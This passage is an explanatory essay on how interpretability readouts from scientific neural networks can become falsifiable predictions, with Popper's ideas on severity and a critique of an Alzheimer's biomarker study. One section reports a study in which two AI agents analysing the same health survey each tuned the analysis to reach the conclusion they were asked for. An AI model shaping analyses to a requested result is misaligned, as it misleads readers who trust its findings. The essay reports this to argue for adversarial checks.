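# Turning features found inside AI models into scientific predictions that could fail

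## What is a feature readout, and when does it become a prediction about the world?

Scientists train neural networks on data such as protein sequences, gene activity in single cells, medical scans and planetary orbits. The networks often predict well, but they have millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at these which regularities in the data a network relies on. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by recording what happens inside a network as it processes an input. They look for internal quantities that correlate with something recognisable, such as a binding site on a protein or the length of a DNA fragment. Some hope to learn new science this way. To do that, they have to make several decisions to get from a pattern inside the network to a claim about proteins or patients that an experiment could show to be wrong.

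### Activations, features and labels

In an invented example, a network receives magnified photographs of leaf surfaces taken before a drought and estimates the probability that the drought will kill each tree. For each photograph, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called the layer's *activations*. One layer's list has 512 numbers, each the output of one unit (also called a neuron), and a researcher can record all of them for every photograph. A *feature* is a single unit, or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of units), whose activity correlates with some property of the input.

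Researchers came to prefer directions because single units looked muddled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition: a network that runs out of units folds unrelated things together. The usual remedy is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that splits activations into many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as rebuilding any activation from a selection of entries in a large dictionary. In symbols, the SAE approximates the list of activations x as

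x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that direction is present in the photograph at hand. In the simplest version, training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the sum of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. The leaf SAE might have 4,000 features, with perhaps 30 of them active on any one leaf.

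Suppose feature 212 has an activation of zero on most photographs and a high activation on a few. A researcher looks at the photographs with the highest activations, sees leaf surfaces crowded with pores (the openings through which a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water), and writes "densely packed pores". That description is the feature's *label*. The *readout* is the feature's activation on each photograph, together with the label if there is one.

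Researchers now disagree about whether the second network is needed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread its early evidence for superposition. After ordinary improvements to the design of one old image model, 99 to 100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that units are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This evidence comes from image and language models, so it may not carry over to a model of genomes. The dispute matters little here, because a unit and an SAE direction both give one number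 per input, and someone still has to work out what that number stands for.

Readouts are now often plain text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into an activation. They train the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. This training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, although they did become more informative over training in three of the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely, and that translating activations into text is proving tractable but is not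 yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence in safety work. These descriptions are still readouts with labels attached, although fluent text is easier to mistake for an explanation than a column of numbers is.

A label, in either format, is a guess about the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats each description as a hypothesis and distinguishes descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what the feature adds to the model's output, which can differ a good deal. For example, Shone and Dunlap show a unit in a Llama language model that adds the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper), but the automated description of its activations leaves the name out. To check the label on feature 212, a researcher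 would use photographs that weren't used to write it, including near misses such as leaves with many dark specks that are not pores. If the label passed, "densely packed pores" would be a good description of the feature, but the researcher would not yet have learned anything about trees.

### Microscope AI

*Microscope AI* is the proposal to learn about the world by studying a model's insides instead of deploying the model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger writing as evhub (2019), presented it as one of four ways Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought interpretability research could make advanced AI safer. Developers would train a predictive model on a body of data, inspect what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do, without needing to build an AI agent that acts by itself. Olah's example was a microscope version of Google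 Translate, which people would value as an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network, not for its translations. In a comment on the post, Olah credited the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen as a deep influence, and credited Nick Cammarata, who now defends single units, with the term.

Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents, and counted mainly on other uses of interpretability. There was also little early evidence that microscopes worked. In a later review under the same post, Daniel Filan used go as a test case. Players had learned a great deal from the moves and win probabilities of strong programs, but Filan knew of no new go knowledge gained from the programs' internals. Researchers have since extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero's internals and taught them to top grandmasters, so the method can work at least in domains fully defined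 by the rules of a game.

Outside games, there is a further gap between the data and the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes an earlier essay in which Olah compared a network to a telescope, which we can look through to learn about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars. He wrote that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. Even if he is right, the data are a sample that somebody collected in a particular place and way.

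### Claims about the model and claims about the world

The leaf network normally outputs a prediction about one tree, such as a 70% chance of dying, which can be checked against what happens in the drought. But the output doesn't explain why the tree is at risk, and even a long run of accurate outputs doesn't show which regularity makes them accurate.

"The network represents pore density and uses it" is a *claim about the model*. A researcher can test it by running the same photographs again after *ablation* of feature 212 (removing its contribution) and checking whether the predicted probabilities change. Testing a *claim about the world*, such as "Trees with denser pores die more often in droughts", requires observing actual trees.

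Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose most of the dense-pored leaves in the training photographs came from one hillside with thin soil. The network might then rely on pore density, and ablation would confirm it. The outputs for trees on that hillside would be accurate, even though pore density had nothing to do with survival anywhere else. Alternatively, feature 212 might respond to the gloss of the leaf, so that its label is wrong, but the idea about pores that the researcher drew from the label could still be correct.

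*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model from inferring something about a phenomenon, meaning a real-world process that random variables can describe. According to the paper, current methods conflate these two goals, and researchers often imply that the effects they find also hold in the world, even though they know their analyses describe models.

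In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. They cite protein language models in which SAEs recovered features that match known binding sites and structural motifs. In two models of single cells, however, the internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on planetary orbits and found that the networks predicted the paths accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that explanatory structure cannot simply be extracted after training and that developers have to encourage it during training, as their own proposed design would. That seems too general given the protein results, though those features matched concepts that biologists already had and so were not discoveries.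 The orbit case establishes only that accurate prediction is not good evidence that a network contains the true law.

### From readout to test

So a claim about the world needs evidence of its own, and a readout can at most suggest what to look for. For feature 212 the route from one to the other might go like this:

1. **Readout.** The activation of feature 212 on each photograph.
2. **Label.** "Densely packed pores."
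3. **Claim about the world.** Trees with denser pores are more likely to die in a drought.
4. **Measurable quantity.** Pores per square millimetre, counted under a microscope on the undersides of three mature leaves from each tree. This choice is the *operationalisation*. Another researcher might prefer the total area of the pores, or their number per leaf, and could get a different answer.
5. **Statistical hypothesis.** On hillsides that supplied no training photographs, the trees that die in the next drought will have a higher mean pore density than the trees that survive.
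6. **Test.** Count the pores now, wait for the drought, and compare.

The readout becomes a prediction about the world at step 5, the first step where a definite result would count against it. If the research stops at step 3 and later counts don't support the claim, the researcher can always reply that it concerned some other aspect of the pores, or other trees. A label such as DNA fragment length, from an Alzheimer's blood-test study, also leaves open which aspect is meant and which cases it covers.

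Step 4 also removes the network from the measurement. A researcher could skip the counting and measure the activation of feature 212 on new photographs instead. The result would still be a prediction, possibly one useful to foresters, but it would be about whatever feature 212 responds to. If the feature responds to gloss, a successful prediction would not show that pores matter.

### How much a prediction forbids

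The hypothesis in step 5 gives only a direction. The same feature could lead to predictions that rule out fewer outcomes or many more. In the table, the odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving.

| Form of prediction | Prediction from feature 212 | Results it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Something is related | Pore density and death in drought are related | A relation of exactly zero |
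| Direction | Trees that die have denser pores than survivors | No difference, or a difference the other way |
| Ordering | Mean density rises from unharmed to damaged to dead trees | Five of the six possible orders, and ties |
| Interval | Trees that die average 20 to 40 more pores per square millimetre | Any difference below 20 or above 40 |
| Functional form | Every extra 50 pores per square millimetre multiply the odds of death by the same factor | Thresholds, plateaus and every other shape of curve |
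| Point value | That factor is 1.5, within measurement error | Every other factor |

If pores had nothing to do with survival, chance in the sampling would still produce the predicted direction half the time and the predicted order of three equally large groups about one time in six. The bottom half of the ranking is rougher. An interval's place depends on its width, since "1 to 200 more pores" rules out hardly more than a direction does. A functional form excludes nearly every curve but leaves the constants free. The one in the table would hold even with a factor below 1, which would mean that dense pores protect the trees, so a researcher who believes in the direction has to state it separately. How much a prediction rules out also affects the *severity* of its test, which is the probability that the test would have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

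### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose the drought comes and the researcher compares 100 trees that died with 100 that survived. The dead trees average 230 pores per square millimetre and the survivors 200, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 60 in each group.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no difference to find, which here means that trees that die and trees that survive have the same mean pore density in the whole population. The *p-value*, here below 0.001, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

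*Power* is the probability that a study will give a p-value below the chosen threshold, usually 0.05, when an effect of a given size exists. With 100 trees in each group, the power to detect a true difference of 30 pores is about 94%. With 20 in each group, it falls to about one in three, so failing to find the difference would be only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The *effect size* is how large the difference or relation is. Researchers can report it in the original units, here 30 pores per square millimetre, or in standard deviations, here half of one, which allows comparison with studies that measured something else. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For these trees, it runs from about 13 to 47 pores per square millimetre.

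*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random case scores above a random control. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect separation. If the pore densities in both groups follow bell curves, the AUROC here is about 0.64, so a random dead tree will have denser pores than a random survivor about 64 times in 100. A measurement can therefore have a p-value below 0.001 and still separate individual dead trees from survivors rather poorly.

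The observed difference of 30 is also in the middle of the predicted range of 20 to 40, but the confidence interval extends past both ends of that range. Two hundred trees are therefore too few to tell whether the interval prediction is right, though they do support the predicted direction.

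## Why does one feature support so many different claims?

The leaf example had one label and one obvious thing to count, but real readouts allow more choices. In a January 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease, researchers started with nine features that could all be labelled "fragment length". Turning that label into quantities they could measure in a blood sample gave them 2,478 candidates.

### From nine features to 2,478 candidates

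Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain disease, trained a 7-billion-parameter network called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments, and on the methyl groups attached to it (small chemical marks that affect which genes are active). Another network pools Pleiades's activations, first over the fragments from each region of the genome and then over the regions, to estimate whether the person who gave the blood has Alzheimer's disease.

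Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a joint project with Prima Mente, describes how researchers investigated what Pleiades relied on. They began with probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a known property from a network's activations. Methylation and fragment length were easy to recover from the model's last layer, but a fragment's position in the genome was harder. Probes only show that information is present, so the team also trained an SAE on that layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the final answer would change if a feature's activation changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to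 Alzheimer's disease.

To measure "fragment length", the team had to choose how to summarise the lengths of the millions of fragments in a blood sample, and where in the genome to look. They chose seven summaries, including the mean, the median, percentiles and the share of fragments in certain size ranges. They computed each summary in 354 regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements. Besides the readout, they drew on cancer research, where fragment length is already an active topic.

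To reduce differences between laboratory batches, the team also replaced each value with its rank among the same person's 354 regions, which changed what the candidates meant. If Alzheimer's disease made every fragment in the blood five base pairs (letters of DNA) shorter, the ranking of regions by mean length would stay the same, and the analysis would miss the change. The candidates therefore describe how fragment length varies between regions within one person. The study did not test whether patients have shorter DNA fragments overall.

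The team then selected 11 of the 2,478 measurements and combined them in a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted measurements to give a probability.

### The results and their intervals

The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and the team reports that patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. The test data came from 25 people in a separate cohort called OPTIMA, which differed mainly in age, diagnostic method and any effects of sample collection and sequencing. For comparison, the team applied the same selection procedure to two older kinds of measurement, methylation rates in each region and estimates of how many fragments came from each type of cell.

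| Measurements in the classifier | Tested on | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | OPTIMA | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | OPTIMA | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | OPTIMA | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | OPTIMA | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
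| All three | Parkinson's disease dataset | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

The interval for length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence that length separates patients from controls better than chance. The intervals for methylation and cell type include 0.5. Goodfire concludes that length generalises better than the older measurements, but the support for this is weaker than it looks, because the intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. The overlap doesn't prove that the two are equally good, especially since both results come from the same 25 people. A proper comparison needs an interval for the difference between the two AUROCs, which the write-up doesn't give.

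With so few people, a single patient can also change the result a lot. If the 25 were 12 patients and 13 controls, the AUROC would depend on 156 patient-control pairs. If one patient's score fell from above all the controls to below all of them, the AUROC would drop by about 0.08.

The comparison with Parkinson's disease is statistically clearer, since the classifier's interval for Parkinson's ends at 0.62 and its interval for Alzheimer's disease begins at 0.66. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but the classifier could also have failed because a laboratory collected or sequenced the Parkinson's samples differently.

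The researchers acknowledge much of this. They describe the study as an early proof of concept with a small sample from a limited population, and say they can't use interpretability to determine whether a feature reflects the biology of the disease or an artefact of data collection. They claim that the method helps to decide which hypotheses to pursue first, which seems fair.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It sells interpretability services, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* is a customer story about its client Prima Mente that ends by inviting other partners. It is still worded with some care, saying that the results could lead to clinical use "if validated" and that a publication will follow. The trade outlet GEN was less careful and reported that Pleiades had demonstrated the value of fragmentation patterns as a new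 class of biomarker. GEN also described a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 British sites but gave no fragment-length results from it. The research post says that validation in larger cohorts is under way, but no results from that work appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### How many candidates would pass by chance

Suppose none of the 2,478 measurements had any relation to Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers had tested each one separately and accepted every p-value below 0.05. They could expect 0.05 × 2,478, or about 124, to pass by chance. Many of the measurements are closely related, since the mean and median length in one region usually rise and fall together. This doesn't change the expected number, but it makes the number in any one sample less predictable.

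The team's method was stricter. It drew 100 bootstrap samples, ran the selection on each one, and kept only the 11 measurements that were selected in at least 90. Each bootstrap sample is a random draw of 81 people from the original 81, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. Requiring a measurement to be selected in so many samples removes candidates that look useful only because of a few unusual people. As a rough guide to how strict this is, if the selection within each sample worked like a test at the 5% level, a measurement would need a p-value of about 0.001 in the original data to be selected 90 times in 100. About 3 worthless candidates would then get through instead of 124.

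However, every bootstrap sample comes from the same 81 people. If the patients among them happened to have unusual fragments in some region, most of the bootstrap samples would contain that coincidence. All of them would also contain any systematic error, such as one caused by processing the patients' and controls' blood on different days. The 25 people from OPTIMA therefore matter more than the selection procedure, despite being so few.

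The test on those 25 people evaluated the 11 measurements only in combination. Three good measurements and eight useless ones could produce an AUROC of 0.78, so the result doesn't support a claim about any single region. The team lists genes near the selected regions, including some known risk genes for Alzheimer's disease, but notes that further work must establish whether the regions regulate those genes. With 354 regions to choose from, it would be surprising if none of the selected ones were near a gene with a plausible connection to the brain.

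### Where the extra claims come from

The team counted the seven summaries and 354 regions as choices, but not the earlier choices about how to word the label or the later ones about how to report the result.

| What the label leaves open | Some possibilities for "fragment length matters" |
|---|---|
| Wording | Length in general; an excess of short fragments; one special length |
| Measure | The mean; the share below a cut-off; the rank of one region among others |
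| Population | People like the Oxford participants; people with early symptoms; all older adults |
| Outcome | A clinical diagnosis; changes in the brain; any neurodegenerative disease |
| Shape of the relation | A steady trend; a threshold; a rise at both extremes |
| Cause or correlation | The disease alters the fragments; a third factor alters both; sample handling alters the fragments |

Three possibilities for each of six choices make 3⁶ = 729 claims, and more than 250,000 if each claim can also be about any one of the 354 regions. Some combinations make little sense, but many of the rest are different enough that one could be true and a similar one false. For example, if a disease produced more very short fragments and more very long ones, the mean length might not change, and a researcher would then find an effect by measuring the share of short fragments but not by measuring the mean.

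*Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection* (Velculescu, 2026) examined DNA fragments in the blood of 1,576 people and found changes that came from the liver and from immune activity. A vague label such as "abnormal fragmentation" would therefore fit liver disease as well as it fits Alzheimer's disease. Yet the classifier for liver disease, developed on 423 people and validated on 221 others, had limited cross-reactivity with other conditions. The exact pattern of fragmentation seems to contain information about the disease that is missing from the label.

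The choice between cause and correlation is the hardest to settle from inside a network. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the single-cell models Geneformer and scGPT. It found that between 29 and 59% of the features in a layer matched entries in databases of biological knowledge, but that the features contained little about regulation. A researcher could read a database label such as "immune response" as a claim that certain genes drive the response, that they become active during it, or only that they tend to be active in the same cells.

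This problem is much older than neural networks. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *The power of quantitative thinking* (2006) that the evidence in clinical fields often fits more than one claim because too little is quantified. For example, ten independent yes-or-no choices about how to interpret a patient's remarks give 1,024 possible readings. With that many available, a psychoanalyst will nearly always find one that suits the patient, so a good fit is poor evidence that the reading is right.

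### Different autoencoders, different features

The nine features also depend on the researcher's choices. Before training an SAE, a researcher picks its size and a random seed, which determines its starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature of one SAE with the most similar available feature of another, and counted the pair as shared if the two matched closely both in what activates them and in the direction they add to the reconstruction. SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Those trained on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE.

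A convincing label doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would contain the same feature. Features that don't recur are harder to describe on average, but there are plenty of exceptions. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well when the feature was active (it scored 0.865 out of 1). The closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words.

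The size of an SAE also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The larger ones contained some information the smaller ones missed, but they also merged simple features into compound ones. In their illustration, a small SAE has separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single feature for "blue square", because training rewards having fewer features active at once. Leask and colleagues also split a feature for "Einstein" into components such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of size is subjective and advise researchers to try several. The size a scientist chooses can therefore determine whether a hypothesis is about one property or a combination of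 two.

More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features came back nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the SAEs were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones did. Even the unstable features lay within a similar region of activation space from run to run, so the SAEs were often dividing the same information in different ways.

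More training data helps, though the usual measures of quality may not show that it is needed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). In one set of experiments with the language model Gemma 2, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. But even the SAEs trained on the least data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did.

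Features found in models of scientific data have so far recurred poorly across random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of a small model of medical records, only 21% of features recurred across three seeds, and the paper warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, describes the results from different seeds as "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same network.

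A second SAE trained on Pleiades would probably still point to fragment length, because the probes found it without any SAE. But it might contain six length features or fifteen, with different ranges. The Alzheimer's result is therefore better supported as a claim about length in general than as nine claims about what each feature responds to, though the general claim is vaguer.

### Telling two readings apart

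Sometimes two labels fit every input that anyone has examined. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. "The doctor" doesn't specify a gender in English, but the Spanish translation has to, and the model chooses the masculine *el doctor*. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a researcher might find a neuron that makes the model write *el* and is active for exactly the sentences about these male doctors. Labeling the neuron "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, while labeling it "male" would mean that the model is only following Spanish grammar.

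The two labels make different predictions for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a nurse. Lee and colleagues argue that only differing predictions like these, for new kinds of data, can show which label is correct. More sentences of the original kind won't help, because both labels fit all of them. Ablating the neuron on those sentences wouldn't help either, because both labels predict the same effect.

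For the Alzheimer's study, the equivalent of a female doctor would be a blood sample in which the disease is present without its possible confounders, or the reverse. If one laboratory handled all the samples in the same way and in random order, the length measurements should still separate patients from controls if they track the disease, but not if they track the handling. The OPTIMA cohort partly serves this purpose because its samples had a different history, but its patients and controls could still differ in some way other than the disease.

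Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a claim about the geometry of activations predicts only as much as the specific quantity a researcher commits to. In the Alzheimer's study, for example, the team plotted the activations, found that fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and looked for lengths at which the curvature stood out. Goodfire's write-up reports a minimum of curvature near 167 base pairs in one passage and peaks at 147 and 167 in a later one. The typical length of DNA wound around one of the protein spools in a cell's nucleus, plus a short connecting piece, is 167 base pairs. One of the two reports may be a slip, but Goodfire concludes from both that the model may devote extra capacity to these lengths. Unless someone specifies in advance whether curvature should rise or fall at an important length, either result will look like confirmation.

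### When claims become cheap

Until recently, the time needed for analysis limited how many of these possibilities anyone could pursue. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that AI agents have removed that limit. An agent that writes software can check its work by running the program, but an agent that analyses an existing dataset has no such check, so it can keep adjusting the analysis until the result looks publishable.

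Two agents analysed the same American health survey. One was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Each could decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to construct the outcome, as long as an epidemiologist could defend the choices. The first agent found that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no relation (p = 0.855).

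The two results are less contradictory than they sound. The second agent reported its estimate per nanomole. Converted to the first agent's units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Both analyses are compatible with an effect of about 0.045 points on a scale from 0 to 27, which would hardly matter. The results differ mostly in their wording, "there is an association" versus "there is no evidence of an association". Still, each agent reported the conclusion its instructions called for, and a reader who saw only one analysis would have had no reason to suspect this.

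Interpretability gives such agents a lot of material. The SAEs for the two single-cell models together contain 107,052 features. An agent could label each one, turn each label into several claims, and search public datasets for one where some version of a claim reaches significance.

Fa and Culjak propose that anyone who uses agents in this way should also have them try to refute the claim, and should publish the attempts. Agents make refutation easier too, so there is less excuse for leaving it out. They point to a system called POPPER, which already designs and runs series of these tests, although only on existing data, and they want agents to help design new experiments as well. This seems right, but it only works if the claim is definite enough to refute. Defenders of "fragment length matters" could dismiss a failed test in the same way as defenders of the vague claim about pores, unless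 they had named the measure, the regions and the direction of the difference before the agent looked at the data.

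## What makes a prediction risky?

As a student in Vienna in 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper grew dissatisfied with theories that seemed to fit every case. He was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler in clinics for working-class children at the time. In the lecture *Science* (Popper, 1962), he recalls telling Adler about a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he hadn't seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

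### The drowning child and the eclipse

Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first act as repression and the second as sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something admirable. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one had to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. He came to see this as a weakness, though admirers of the theories saw it as their great strength. If a theory would have fitted whatever the man did, then what he did can't count in its favour.

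Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's general theory of relativity. According to the theory, the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars close to the Sun in the sky should appear slightly further from it than they really are. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during a total eclipse, and they compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the expedition had clearly found no shift, that would have refuted the theory, and no shift is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. Popper calls a prediction like this *risky*.

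According to a footnote in the lecture, this is slightly too simple, because classical physics also predicts about half of the shift if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. A Newtonian could therefore have predicted the direction of the shift, and only its size could distinguish the theories (1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge for Einstein's, about 0.87 for Newton's). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the eclipse as a test of magnitude. Much of the risk in this famous prediction therefore came from specifying how large the shift would be.

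### Why precise and general claims say more

*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) defines the *empirical content* of a claim as the class of its potential falsifiers, meaning all the possible observations that would contradict it. A claim that rules out more observations therefore gives more information about the world.

A claim can forbid more by being more precise or more general, and Popper illustrates both with orbits. "All planets move in ellipses" forbids every planetary orbit that isn't an ellipse. "All planets move in circles" is more precise, because circles are a special kind of ellipse, so it also forbids elongated ellipses. "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses" is more general, because it also covers comets and moons. Any observation that refuted the original claim would refute both of these, but not the other way round. However, this comparison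 can't show whether the more precise claim or the more general one has more content, because each forbids some orbits that the other allows.

Claims about curves can also be compared by how many observations it takes to refute them. Three points determine a circle, so an astronomer needs at least four observed positions to refute the claim that an orbit is circular. An ellipse takes five points to determine, so refuting an elliptical orbit takes at least six. Popper suspected that Kepler found the true shape of the orbits partly because he started with circles, which the data could quickly rule out. The same count applies to an equation that a researcher draws from a network's activations, because each constant fitted to the data increases the number of observations needed to refute the equation.

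A claim with more content is less probable. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than "It will rain on Friday", and it can be wrong in more ways. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, concludes that scientists can't aim for both high content and high probability. Scientists who wanted only to be right would do best to make claims with almost no content.

### Corroboration

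Popper calls a theory *corroborated* when it survives a serious attempt to refute it. Its degree of corroboration describes how well it has stood up to tests so far. Agreement with the known facts isn't enough, because anyone can construct a theory that fits them. The severity of the tests matters more than the number of successes. People have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge of the electron, yet Popper judges Robert Millikan's value for that charge to be better corroborated than "All crows are black", because a measurement could so easily have contradicted an exact value. Repeating a test adds less corroboration each time, because once everybody expects a result, obtaining it again involves little risk.

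Popper denied that corroboration is a probability, for two main reasons. First, the more content a theory has, the less probable it is, so if the best-corroborated theory were the most probable one, theories with the least content would rank highest. Second, "this theory is probably true" is itself a claim about the world that goes beyond the observations. Anyone who makes it must either accept it without evidence or call it probable in turn, which raises the same question about the new claim. A statement of corroboration avoids this regress because it only reports on past tests and follows from the theory and the accepted observations.

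The first argument seems right, but it shows only that probability can't be the whole aim of science. The drawback of the second is that you can't learn what to expect next from a report about the past, and a doctor deciding whether to rely on a blood test for Alzheimer's disease wants to know what to expect.

### A measure of severity

In a technical appendix to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper proposes a formula for the severity of a test. Let h be the hypothesis, e the result and b the background knowledge, which is everything the researchers take for granted during the test. Then

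severity = [P(e given h and b) − P(e given b)] / [P(e given h and b) + P(e given b)]

The first probability is how strongly people would expect the result if the hypothesis were true. The second is how strongly they would expect it from background knowledge alone. The score is 0 if the two are equal, and it approaches 1 when a result is likely under the hypothesis but would otherwise be very surprising.

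Suppose a predicted result has a probability of 0.95 if the hypothesis is true, with the remaining 0.05 allowing for bad luck in sampling. If the prediction is only that patients will have a higher value than controls, its probability based on background knowledge might be 0.5. The score is (0.95 − 0.5) / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.31. If the predicted range is so narrow that its probability based on background knowledge is only 0.05, the score is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.90. Paul Meehl's critique of psychology starts from the weakness of predictions that, like the first, only say which group will have the higher value.

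Popper also gives a second version, which divides the first probability by the second and always ranks tests in the same order as the first version. In the example, it gives 1.9 for the directional prediction and 19 for the narrow one. By the rules of probability, a successful result also multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by this ratio. A hypothesis would rise from 1% to 1.9% after the directional success, and from 1% to 19% after the narrow one. Popper was therefore right that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be improbable, but his measure is more closely tied to probability than his rhetoric suggests.

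A hypothesis that is already probable can't score well, whatever it predicts. If a hypothesis has a probability of one half on background knowledge alone, the result it predicts is already at least half as probable as it would be if the hypothesis were true, so the score can't exceed one third. Only a hypothesis with an initial probability of about 5% or less can score 0.90.

These decimals shouldn't be taken too seriously. Outside games of chance and statistical hypotheses, Popper saw no way to assign such probabilities other than 0 and 1. For most scientific claims, the formula can at best show which of two predictions is riskier.

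### What a single score can't do

Popper hoped for a single measure of corroboration that would reflect both how well a hypothesis had predicted the evidence and how informative the hypothesis was. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, proves that no formula can do this using only the probability of the hypothesis, the probability of the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis.

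His first result concerns two conditions that sound reasonable. Under one, if rival hypotheses A and B predict the evidence equally well, but the evidence would be less likely if A were false than if B were false, then A is better corroborated. Under the other, a bolder hypothesis should at least sometimes be as well corroborated as a safer one that predicts the evidence equally well.

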